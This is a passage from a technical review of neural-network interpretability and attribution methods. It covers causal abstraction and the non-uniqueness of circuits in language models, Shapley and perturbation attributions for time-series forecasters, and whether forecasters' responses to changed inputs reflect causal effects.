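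To check that the graphs were stable, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, weakening the connections to between about 1% and 50% of their strength. Between 98% and 100% of the units appeared in every run. The graphs therefore depend little on how much the connections are weakened, but they may still be incomplete. Cutting one unit at a time would miss both units in the sentiment example, since each compensates for the loss of the other.

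Another problem is choosing what replaces the removed value, which is as hard inside the network as at the inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The selected neurons had nearly the same activation for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, with no sign that it removed information about a particular city. Ahmad and colleagues' graphs could include such units too, because cutting a connection is equivalent to sending zero through it.

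### Matching the network to a simpler program

*Causal abstraction* tests a claim such as "the network carries the one" as part of a whole algorithm. The researcher writes a simpler causal model, which here adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable, and adds the tens digits and the carry. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always lead to matching outputs. This is stricter than requiring the same answers when nobody intervenes.

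A network may spread the carry over many units, so the test also needs an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's activations for the base and source problems. We combine the coordinates assigned to the carry from $\phi(h_s)$ with the remaining coordinates from $\phi(h_b)$, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the remaining layers. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of problem pairs for which the network's answer then matches the simple model's answer after the same swap.

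A common method, distributed alignment search, finds $\phi$ by training it to make the answers match. It usually restricts $\phi$ to rotations, on the assumption that networks encode concepts along straight lines in the space of activations.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues want researchers who make claims about a network's internals to specify three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity they want to estimate, such as the average change in the sentiment score when a certain vector is added to layer 12. The *intervention class* is the set of changes they consider, such as adding that vector at various strengths. The *equivalence class* contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, if every positive review in the data is about food and every negative one is about films, the vector could represent either sentiment or topic.

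They also apply Pearl's three levels to the field's methods. Evidence at one level, they argue, does not support claims at a higher one. Their tables, in condensed form, come to this:

| Method | Common conclusion | What the evidence supports | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients) | These inputs are responsible for the output | The output's sensitivity near this input, or a contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Association |
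| Probes | The network represents the concept and computes with it | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | Association |
| Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few learned features | The features are a unique set of concepts | One sparse description reconstructs the activations well | Association |
| Automatically written descriptions of features | The feature stands for the concept named | The description predicts when the feature is active | Association |
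| Activation patching and circuit search | This is the circuit behind the behaviour | Changing this circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Steering, which adds a vector to the activations | The network has an internal variable for the concept | Adding the vector shifts the output | Intervention |

The table is useful, but its first row is open to dispute. Joshi and colleagues count feature attribution as association because it does not intervene on the process that generated the data. But they do count rewording a prompt and rerunning the model as an intervention. By that standard, marginal Shapley values also rest on interventions, as Janzing and colleagues argued, and are associational only as evidence about the world.

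Moving from interventional to counterfactual claims is also easier for networks than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They hold that a counterfactual claim requires inferring the hidden circumstances of the original run. But if a network involves no randomness, anyone can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. Their warning does apply to researchers who know only an average effect over many prompts and make a claim about one of them. It also applies to claims about a concept such as honesty, since rerunning the network doesn't show which activations, if any, represent honesty.

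In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. For example, an author might write that a model "encodes" a property when the method showed only that a probe can read it. The figure depends heavily on how such words are interpreted. A language model rated the claims, and it treated "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, though many authors use them loosely. A more lenient reading of some of these phrases reduces the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures the risk of misreading and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

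### Several mechanisms for one network

Even at the right level, the evidence may fit many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

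Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

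As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In the last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were still found.

The circuit counts overstate the problem, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answers. Also, a circuit that produces the answer when run alone may not be what produces it in the full network. The swapping tests avoid this second problem because they leave the rest of the network in place, but they still could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

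Yavuz looked for the same problem in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model must first identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. With such replacements, Qwen3 began its answer with the intermediate step, such as "Simba", on 9 of 11 two-step questions, Llama on 9 of 11 and Gemma on 8 of 10. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed a model's preferred answer.

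He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen3, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen3, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. This is a small pilot study, but it shows why finding 12 neurons that change the answer does not establish that they are the mechanism.

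*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead estimates whether two networks share an interpretation, without first working out what that interpretation is.

### When the alignment map does the work

Another weakness of causal abstraction is that a powerful alignment map can create the match it is supposed to detect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof's other main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible answer can be reached from some activations in each layer.

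Roughly, the map can then identify which inputs the swapped values came from, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that make the network produce that answer. Because the map itself contains the algorithm, the network need not contain it.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that starts by working out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a simpler task, a small random network reached over 80%.

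However, the map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, so testing on new material can expose some false matches. Rotations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained language model. This favours restricting the map, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations in smaller networks, and a restricted map could miss them.

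In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that even restricted maps can mislead. A simplified network with two internal values, $a$ and $b$, shows how. Let $a$ be 1 if the problem needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but suppose no later layer uses $a$. Let $b$ be 0 for every ordinary problem, and suppose the network adds $10b$ to its answer. Use the coordinates $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$, which amount to a rotation apart from scale, and treat $u$ as the carry.

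| | $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 91 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 29 |
| Base with $u$ from the source | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 81 |

The swap gives 81 and the reverse swap gives 39, both as the carrying algorithm predicts. The test therefore succeeds completely, although the network never uses its record of the carry. The swap worked only because it changed $b$, which was 0 in both original runs.

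Something similar seems to happen in Llama 3.1-8B, a language model that gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. A rotation alone did not match the carrying algorithm well, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions did. When Sutter and colleagues removed those two dimensions from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add, although other parts of the network may have compensated for its removal.

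They also found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model preferred "is" or "are", as if "the woman next to the counter are" were correct English. Nobody would believe that a competent model follows this rule. Carrying is a more dangerous case because it is the mechanism one would expect to find.

### Judging an explanation by its use

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, or even describe the real mechanism, if it helps people do something. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by their results on test tasks chosen because success would bring the researchers closer to their ultimate goal. Méloux and colleagues also think it reasonable to accept several explanations if each helps to predict or control a network. If an engineer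 wants to change a network's answer and can do it with four neurons, it may not matter that four others would also have worked.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail when the data change. In the food and film review example, adding the vector might make every review in the data sound more positive, and an engineer who calls it a sentiment vector would expect it to work on praise for films as well. To claim that the data identify sentiment, the engineer has to assume that sentiment and topic vary separately in the reviews. Here they don't, so the engineer knows in advance that the vector may fail and which reviews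 to try it on.

This is a good argument for stating the condition, but there is little evidence so far that stating it predicts failures better than ordinary testing. Joshi and colleagues explain known failures and leave predicting new ones to future work. They also acknowledge that identifying a feature does not show that the network uses it, and that showing this still requires an intervention. An engineer who can collect positive film reviews can test the vector on them. The condition is more valuable when the cases that matter are not yet available for testing, because the engineer can still check whether the existing data meet it.

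## Which assumptions fail when the inputs form a time series

Many users of forecasting models don't have the access needed to test a network's internals. They can only change the inputs and read the outputs, using methods designed mostly for tables and images. These methods treat a time series as a very wide table. For example, a network that predicts a hospital patient's risk of death from 31 measurements over 48 hours has 1,488 inputs, one for each measurement in each hour, and the method scores each input as a separate column. This relies on several assumptions that are often harmless for a table but usually false for a time series.

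### Five assumptions

One assumption that fails is that the inputs are independent, because autocorrelation can make several inputs in a series carry almost the same information. If a method removes them one at a time, none seems to matter much, because the remaining inputs still supply that information. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) measured this with a simulated forecaster whose target depended on one hidden signal. Two input series recorded that signal with equal noise. When the recordings had a correlation of 0.98, removing them one at a time gave the pair only 50% of the credit that removing both together would justify. Shapley values gave the pair about 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods no longer differed reliably.

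Another assumption is that one input can be changed while the rest stay fixed. The network can still process the altered series, but it may be far from anything in the data. Suppose hourly temperatures are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and each is 0.95 times the one before, plus noise. If the readings at 11:00 and 13:00 are both 2, the noon reading should also be close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Replacing it with the average, 0, puts it almost nine of those standard deviations below its expected value. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures this distortion with statistical distances between the altered series and the original data, and finds much larger distances for ordinary masking than for its own method.

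A change at one time should often affect later values. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, give the example of an app that advises people with diabetes to eat fewer carbohydrates at a certain time. Following the advice would also affect later glucose readings. They therefore propose changing one point, modelling the effect of that change on the rest of the series, and only then rerunning the classifier.

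Changing a single value may also fail to remove its information, because later values still reflect it. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) therefore also mask the values that follow, either to the end of the series or until the series has moved by a set amount. They found that how they masked values can greatly change which explanation method seems best.

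Many methods also assume a neutral baseline. Integrated gradients for time series typically uses zero, according to *TIMING* (2025). In unscaled data, zero can be unrealistic, since it could mean that a city uses no electricity. In data scaled to have a mean of zero, average values always get zero attribution, as black pixels do with a black baseline. A classifier may also have learned to associate zero with a particular class, as *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out. For example, a flat line in a heart recording looks like a loose electrode or a stopped heart.

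Some researchers use the series itself to define what "absent" means. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a forecaster that treats an absent stretch as following the usual seasonal pattern at the current level. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, replace a missing value with the model's own one-step forecast. They tested this on a simulated series in which each value was 0.4 times the previous one minus 0.5 times the one three steps back, plus noise. The scores were high for lags 1 and 3 and close to zero for lag 2. They note that poor forecasts would make poor replacements. The choice of baseline also affects what the scores measure, which is departure from what is usual for the time of day or year with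 the seasonal pattern, and departure from the model's forecast with the second method.

The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison between methods. Zhao and colleagues ranked the inputs of nine forecasters by importance and deleted them in that order. If a ranking is good, the forecasts should get worse quickly. When they replaced deleted values with averages, their Shapley ranking beat PAX-TS, a method that makes small local changes to a series, in 24 of 27 runs. When they used estimates based on the remaining values instead, it won in only 3. They had calculated the Shapley scores with averages, so the test with averages favoured those scores.

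Most methods ignore the order of the inputs. Renumbering the time steps doesn't change their Shapley scores, as long as the predictor still receives each value in its proper place. The formula therefore doesn't account for the fact that Monday can affect Tuesday but not the reverse. Scoring each time step separately can also hide a pattern across steps. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a trading model that recommends selling just after a peak and buying just after a trough. It would recommend selling after prices of 100, 105 and 102 but waiting after 100, 102 and 105, because its advice depends on the shape of the three prices together.

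The last assumption is that an output never becomes an input. Many forecasting models predict distant dates by feeding their own predictions back in, as *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes and as the flight model in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment did. Suppose a weather model forecasts each value as 0.9 times the value six hours earlier. A two-day forecast takes eight steps, so raising today's measurement by 1 raises the forecast by $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. A method that explains only the last step would attribute the forecast entirely to the model's own 42-hour forecast. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, avoids this by taking gradients through the whole chain of steps back to the original input.

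A model that takes its own outputs as inputs can also receive off-distribution inputs before any explanation method alters them. According to *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026), early errors alter later inputs, so the model must predict from states its training may not have covered.

### Methods made for series

TimeSHAP mainly changes what counts as an input. A recurrent network keeps a summary of the past in its hidden state. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that Kernel SHAP changes only the current event and leaves the hidden state alone, so earlier events get no credit. TimeSHAP applies the same formula to the whole sequence and can score whole events, whole features, or single *cells* (one feature of one event). It replaces whatever it removes with averages from the training data.

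A sequence of 100 events has $2^{100}$ subsets, so TimeSHAP first groups old events that hardly matter. It splits the sequence in two, calculates a Shapley value for each part from four combinations, and moves the split back in time until the older part's value falls below a threshold. It then treats the older part as one input.

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects hijacked bank accounts. They could shorten the flagged sequences to about 10% of their length, and the latest event contributed 41% of the network's score on average. The client's age also received a notably high score, and an audit later confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for older clients, so the attribution had revealed a fault. But TimeSHAP still treats events as independent, and the average of logins and transfers it uses as a baseline is not an event that could occur.

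The choice of which units to remove can also strongly affect the attributions. In the simulation with two recordings of one signal, Zhao and colleagues found that the pair received 347% of its joint value when they computed Shapley values by removing whole series instead of single cells, though the result varied widely between runs.

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) changes the replacement. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, train a generator that produces likely new values given the past. They then measure how much of the latest change in the prediction one new observation explains. Let $P_{t-1}$ be the prediction before the observations at time $t$ arrive and $P_t$ the prediction afterwards. Let $P_{S,t}$ be the prediction when only the observations in $S$ have arrived and the generator fills in the others. The score is

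$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{S,t}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose new measurements raise a patient's predicted risk from 50% to 90%, and the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 80%. The two divergences are 0.368 and 0.037, so heart rate scores 0.331 and explains 90% of the change.

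FIT judges an observation only by the prediction at the same time step, so it misses delayed effects. Leung and colleagues designed WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) to capture them. Let $i_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when the method removes all of a feature's values from time $a$ to time $b$ and a generator refills them from the values before $a$. The score of the value at time $a$ is

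$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b \quad\text{for } a < b, \qquad I(b,b) = i_b^b.$$

The method then averages this over a window of later predictions. In a simulation where the outcome changed some time after a spike in one series, WinIT scored 0.996 at identifying the spikes, where 1 is perfect, and FIT scored 0.002.

The subtraction credits a value with everything one could have predicted from it. When the forecaster in the earlier two-day example uses only today's value, WinIT's formula gives 1.6 to yesterday and 0.4 to today, the same as the asymmetric Shapley scores. WinIT therefore does not separate direct effects from effects that pass through later values.

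Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask learns a mask that gives each cell a number $m$ between 0 and 1. In one version, it blurs each value $x$ by replacing it with $m x + (1-m)\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the same series over nearby time steps. It then adjusts the mask to keep the prediction as close as possible to the original while leaving only a chosen share of the cells unblurred. In a test where exactly one of three series mattered at each moment, Dynamask marked 32% of the cells as important and integrated gradients marked 87%.

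Blurring keeps a smooth series plausible, but it cannot remove a constant level. If a patient's blood glucose stays at the same high value throughout the window, every moving average equals that value. Blurring then has no effect on the prediction, no matter how much the network relies on the level.

### A test with three small predictors

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that standard attribution methods confuse direct effects with effects that pass through other inputs. It defines a *model dependency graph*, which has a point for every input value and every forecast value. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent given all the other inputs and forecasts. Drawing an arrow wherever an explanation method's scores exceed a threshold gives a second graph, and the method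 is *DAG-faithful* if this graph encodes the same dependencies as the first. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.)

The paper reduces this to two conditions:

- *On-manifold evaluation* means that scores depend only on what the predictor does within the data. Two predictors that agree on every case that can occur must get the same scores.
- *Conditional separation* means that an input scores zero if it adds nothing about the forecast once one knows the other inputs.

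The tests use a series with two values, $X_1$ and then $X_2$, and three predictors:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the series follows $X_2 = \delta X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. $X_1$ then affects $f_1$ only through $X_2$, but affects $f_2$ directly as well. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so $X_2 = \delta X_1$ exactly. The bracket in $f_3$ is then always zero, and $f_3$ agrees with $f_1$ on every case that can occur. According to the paper, $x_1$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$, and more than zero under $f_2$. Its three tables, put together, give these average scores for $x_1$:

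| Method | $f_1$ (should be zero) | $f_2$ (should not be zero) | $f_3$ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime, another Shapley method for series | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE, a version of LIME for series | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
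| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients near the input | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the SHAP-type and gradient methods give $x_1$ credit under $f_3$. FIT and WinIT avoid this but miss the direct effect under $f_2$. Dynamask barely detects that effect, at 0.01. The paper counts this as a success but counts TS-MULE's 0.01 under $f_1$ as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.05 would change both classifications.

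The paper nevertheless describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the best starting point, because they use more plausible replacements. It also proposes recording explanations in a *transition tensor*, an array with a separate entry for each combination of source series, target series and time. It does not specify how to calculate the entries so that they meet both conditions.

### Problems with the argument

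According to the paper's theorem, SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general, and according to its proof, both marginal and conditional SHAP give credit to $X_1$ under a predictor like $f_1$. This is true only of conditional SHAP, because marginal SHAP always gives zero to an input that the predictor never uses. The paper's own table lists 0.00 for Kernel SHAP.

The appendix reaches its result by analysing a different score:

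$$\Phi_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\,\bigr|.$$

This is the average amount by which knowing $X_1$ alone changes the expected forecast. The paper calls it "marginal" because it involves only one input, but in the debate over Shapley values it falls under the conditional rule, and Kernel SHAP does not compute it.

The proof then sets $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, which makes $\Phi_1$ the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$, and extends the result to any method whose score is at least some positive multiple of $\Phi_1$. Kernel SHAP does not meet this condition, because its score under $f_1$ is zero. Even if a method does meet it, its scores for $f_1$ and $f_2$ can both lie above the same minimum and still differ. The theorem still holds for marginal SHAP, because $f_3$ provides the counterexample that $f_1$ does not.

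The zeros for WinIT and FIT are also doubtful. The plain gradients in the table imply that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ both had magnitude 0.5. If both are positive, $\beta$ is 1, and $X_1$ and the noise are normal with variance 1, WinIT's formula gives $x_1$ an average score of about 0.09 under $f_1$ and 0.33 under $f_2$ for the final forecast. WinIT passed one test and failed the other, but with these scores both results should be reversed.

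FIT needs a predicted distribution at every time step, but these predictors return one number at the end, so there is no forecast at the first step by which to judge $x_1$. Crabbé and van der Schaar left FIT out of a similar test for this kind of reason, saying that a hand-written regression formula ruled it out. The paper also describes FIT as replacing the observation of interest, when it keeps that observation and replaces the others. The zeros probably reflect a mismatch between the methods and the test, so they are weak evidence that FIT and WinIT miss direct effects in real forecasters.

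The definition of the graph has a more basic problem. When $X_2 = \delta X_1$ exactly, neither input adds information about the forecast once the other is known, so by the paper's definition neither has an arrow to the forecast. The graph should therefore be empty, even though the forecast varies with the inputs. The paper nevertheless draws an arrow from $X_2$.

This can happen even if the inputs are not exact functions of one another. Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's sales as half of today's, and the next day's as a quarter of today's. Each forecast determines the other. The definition holds the other forecast fixed, so there is no arrow from today's sales to either one. Many forecasters predict several days at once, so this is a serious flaw in the definition.

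The paper is inconsistent about the cause of the failures. Its abstract says that the problem is how methods calculate scores, not their use of a single number, but it later calls the problem representational and says that one number per input is not enough. One number can pass all three tests, as the *ghost variables* score shows. Cardenas and colleagues use this score alongside their Shapley measure. They estimate one lag from the others by regression, replace the lag with the estimate, and average the squared change in the forecast. Under $f_1$, $x_1$ scores zero because the predictor ignores it. Under $f_3$, it also scores zero because $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so the estimate equals the true value. Under $f_2$, it scores $0.5^2 \times 0.8 = 0.20$, where 0.8 is the variance of $X_1$ that $X_2$ leaves unexplained.

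However, a score can pass these tests and still not be useful for a smooth series. In the temperature example, the readings on either side explain about 95% of the variance of the noon reading. A ghost-variable score reflects only the remaining 5%, and the same is true of every other reading between two neighbours. All the scores can therefore be small even when the forecast depends heavily on temperature. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness in removing one input at a time, and any score that satisfies conditional separation must have it.

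### Which failures are errors

The paper's two conditions, conditional separation and on-manifold evaluation, come from opposing views of attribution. If every combination of inputs can occur, conditional separation only requires that an input the program ignores score zero, which Janzing and colleagues also required when they defended the marginal rule. On-manifold evaluation comes from those who want explanations to stay within the data. Marginal Shapley values violate on-manifold evaluation under $f_3$, while conditional Shapley values satisfy it but violate conditional separation under $f_1$.

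Whether a result in the tests is an error therefore depends on what the scores are for:

| Result for $x_1$ | Explaining the program | Measuring information | Following the causes among the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit under $f_2$ | Error | Error | Error |
| Credit under $f_1$ | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Different scores under $f_1$ and $f_3$ | Correct | Error | Depends on the method |

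Missing the direct effect of $x_1$ under $f_2$ is an error on every view, because the program reads $x_1$, $x_1$ is informative about the forecast, and changing $x_1$ in the world would change the forecast. It is also an error on every view to give no credit to events stored in a recurrent network's hidden state, or to hold a model's own earlier forecasts fixed while claiming to show how the original data affected the final one.

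An attribution method should give $x_1$ credit under $f_1$ if the user wants to trace a forecast back to its root causes, but not if the user wants to know which numbers the program reads.

The "failure" under $f_3$ is an error only for those who want to stay within the data, since the code of $f_3$ does read $x_1$. With $\gamma$ and $\delta$ at 0.5, a logging fault that raises $x_1$ by 1 without changing $x_2$ lowers the forecast of $f_3$ by 0.25 but leaves that of $f_1$ unchanged. An engineer or a researcher testing the mechanism would want to know that. Among the causal methods, causal Shapley values also distinguish the two predictors, while asymmetric scores do not, because the causal Shapley calculation includes setting $x_2$ without setting $x_1$.

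## Whether a forecaster's response to a changed input is a real effect

A shop owner who wants to know how more advertising would affect sales can run a forecasting model with next week's planned advertising, then with a higher figure, and compare the two forecasts. The difference is the effect on predicted sales, which equals the effect on actual sales only under some conditions.

### When every cause is an input

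Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simple kind of response. They switch a yes-or-no input $X_i$ from 0 to 1, keep the other inputs $x'$ as they are, and average the change in the prediction over a dataset:

$$\mathrm{AMIE}(X_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[P(y \mid X_i = 1, x') - P(y \mid X_i = 0, x')\bigr].$$

AMIE stands for average model intervention effect. According to their theorem, it is non-zero exactly when $X_i$ is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

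1. The data include every variable in the system.
2. No input is a consequence of the outcome.
3. The predictor reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.
4. The data are *faithful* to the causal diagram, which means that variables are independent only where the diagram implies it, and not because two effects happen to cancel.

The reasoning is that once all the direct causes are known, nothing else that precedes the outcome adds information about it, so a perfectly fitted predictor uses only those causes. In the summer example, the best forecast from heat and sales is 3 drownings on a hot day and 1 on a cool day, regardless of sales. The earlier predictor gave sales a weight of 0.5 because it was not perfectly fitted.

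The second condition excludes inputs such as the number of ambulances sent to the beach. A predictor of drownings would respond strongly to that number, although sending more ambulances does not cause drownings.

The result requires much less causal knowledge than causal Shapley values do. An analyst has to know that the inputs come before the outcome, but not how they affect one another. In a time series, past values meet this requirement automatically.

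Even when all four conditions hold, the response measures only a direct effect. If advertising raises sales only by bringing more visitors to a website, and the number of visitors is also an input, the forecaster's response to a change in advertising is zero.

### What hidden causes do

A forecaster of drownings has to rely on ice cream sales if nobody records the temperature. Cheng and colleagues call ice cream sales a *proxy* in this case, meaning an observed effect of a hidden direct cause. An *activator* is an observed cause of a hidden direct cause. Heat is an activator if it leads more people to swim but nobody counts the swimmers. They prove that activators and proxies get non-zero responses just as direct causes do, and consider both acceptable substitutes for the hidden cause.

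This is reasonable for activators, since changing one changes the outcome, but not for proxies if the user wants to act on the result. For example, banning ice cream would not save anyone.

A forecast can also respond to other inputs. Suppose the kiosks sometimes offer a discount at random. High sales are weaker evidence of hot weather when there is a discount, so a good predictor without temperature data will forecast fewer drownings for the same sales, although discounts have nothing to do with drownings. Cheng and colleagues show that an independence test can catch this error because the discount on its own is unrelated to drownings, but some false causes pass that test.

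The paper tests the theorems on random causal diagrams with 40 to 80 variables. By its measure, agreement between true direct causes and non-zero responses was close to 100% when the data included every variable, and about 84% to 99% when some were hidden. Agreement fell to between 69% and 86% when the hidden direct causes had no observed causes or effects.

We can learn little about false alarms from these figures. The printed formula divides the number of variables in either set by the number of true causes, so it can't give less than 100%. The intended measure was probably the share of true causes that got a non-zero response, and false alarms don't lower that share.

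### One question asked of two histories

Hidden causes matter more now that general-purpose forecasters accept planned future values of their inputs. These forecasters are pretrained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tests whether a forecaster's response to a changed plan is an effect or an association.

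The test uses three series. $Z$ could be the demand for a product, $X$ the shop's advertising and $Y$ its sales:

$$\begin{aligned}
Z_t &= 0.6\,Z_{t-1} + \text{noise}\\
X_t &= 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \alpha Z_{t-1} + \text{noise}\\
Y_t &= 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \beta X_t + \gamma Z_{t-1} + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}$$

Each noise term has variance 1. Raising advertising by 1 today raises today's sales by $\beta$. Demand is a confounder because the shop advertises more after demand rises, with strength $\alpha$, and demand also raises sales directly, with strength $\gamma$.

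Bai gives a forecaster one of two histories. In the observational history, advertising follows demand. In the randomized history, $\alpha$ is zero, as it would be if the shop had set its advertising by lottery. In both cases, the forecaster's response is the change in its next-step forecast when planned advertising goes up by one unit. The true effect is $\beta$ in both, so a forecaster that has identified it should have the same response after either history. The *confounding gap* is the average response after observational histories minus the average response after randomized ones.

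A gap of zero does not prove that the forecaster is right, because a forecaster that ignores advertising also has a gap of zero. So Bai also reports the forecaster's answer after a randomized history, which should equal $\beta$.

### Why the best forecaster can be wrong about effects

Forecasters are trained to minimize error on recorded data. The forecaster with the smallest expected squared error predicts $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{history}, X = x]$, the average outcome in cases with the same history where advertising was $x$. In the recorded data, high advertising usually came with high demand. When a user enters a higher advertising figure, the forecast therefore also reflects higher demand, although the user's decision has no effect on demand.

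Bai writes the change in the forecast as the true effect plus a confounding term. That term disappears if the forecaster's inputs block every back-door path from advertising to sales. Here the only back-door path runs through demand, so the inputs need to include demand over the forecast period.

We can work through the case where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all 1 and past demand is visible, but future demand isn't. A least-squares regression of $Y_t$ on $Y_{t-1}$, $X_t$ and $Z_{t-1}$ recovers the correct coefficients from a long history. To forecast, it also needs values for future demand. Bai's reference method estimates them from advertising, as $gX_t$, where $g$ is the slope from regressing demand on advertising:

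$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}(Z) &= \frac{1}{1 - 0.6^2} = 1.5625\\
\mathrm{Cov}(Z_{t-1}, X_t) &= \frac{1.5625}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.6} = 2.232\\
\mathrm{Var}(X) &= \frac{1 + 1.5625 + 0.6 \times 2.232}{1 - 0.5^2} = 5.202\\
g &= \frac{2.232}{5.202} = 0.43
\end{aligned}$$

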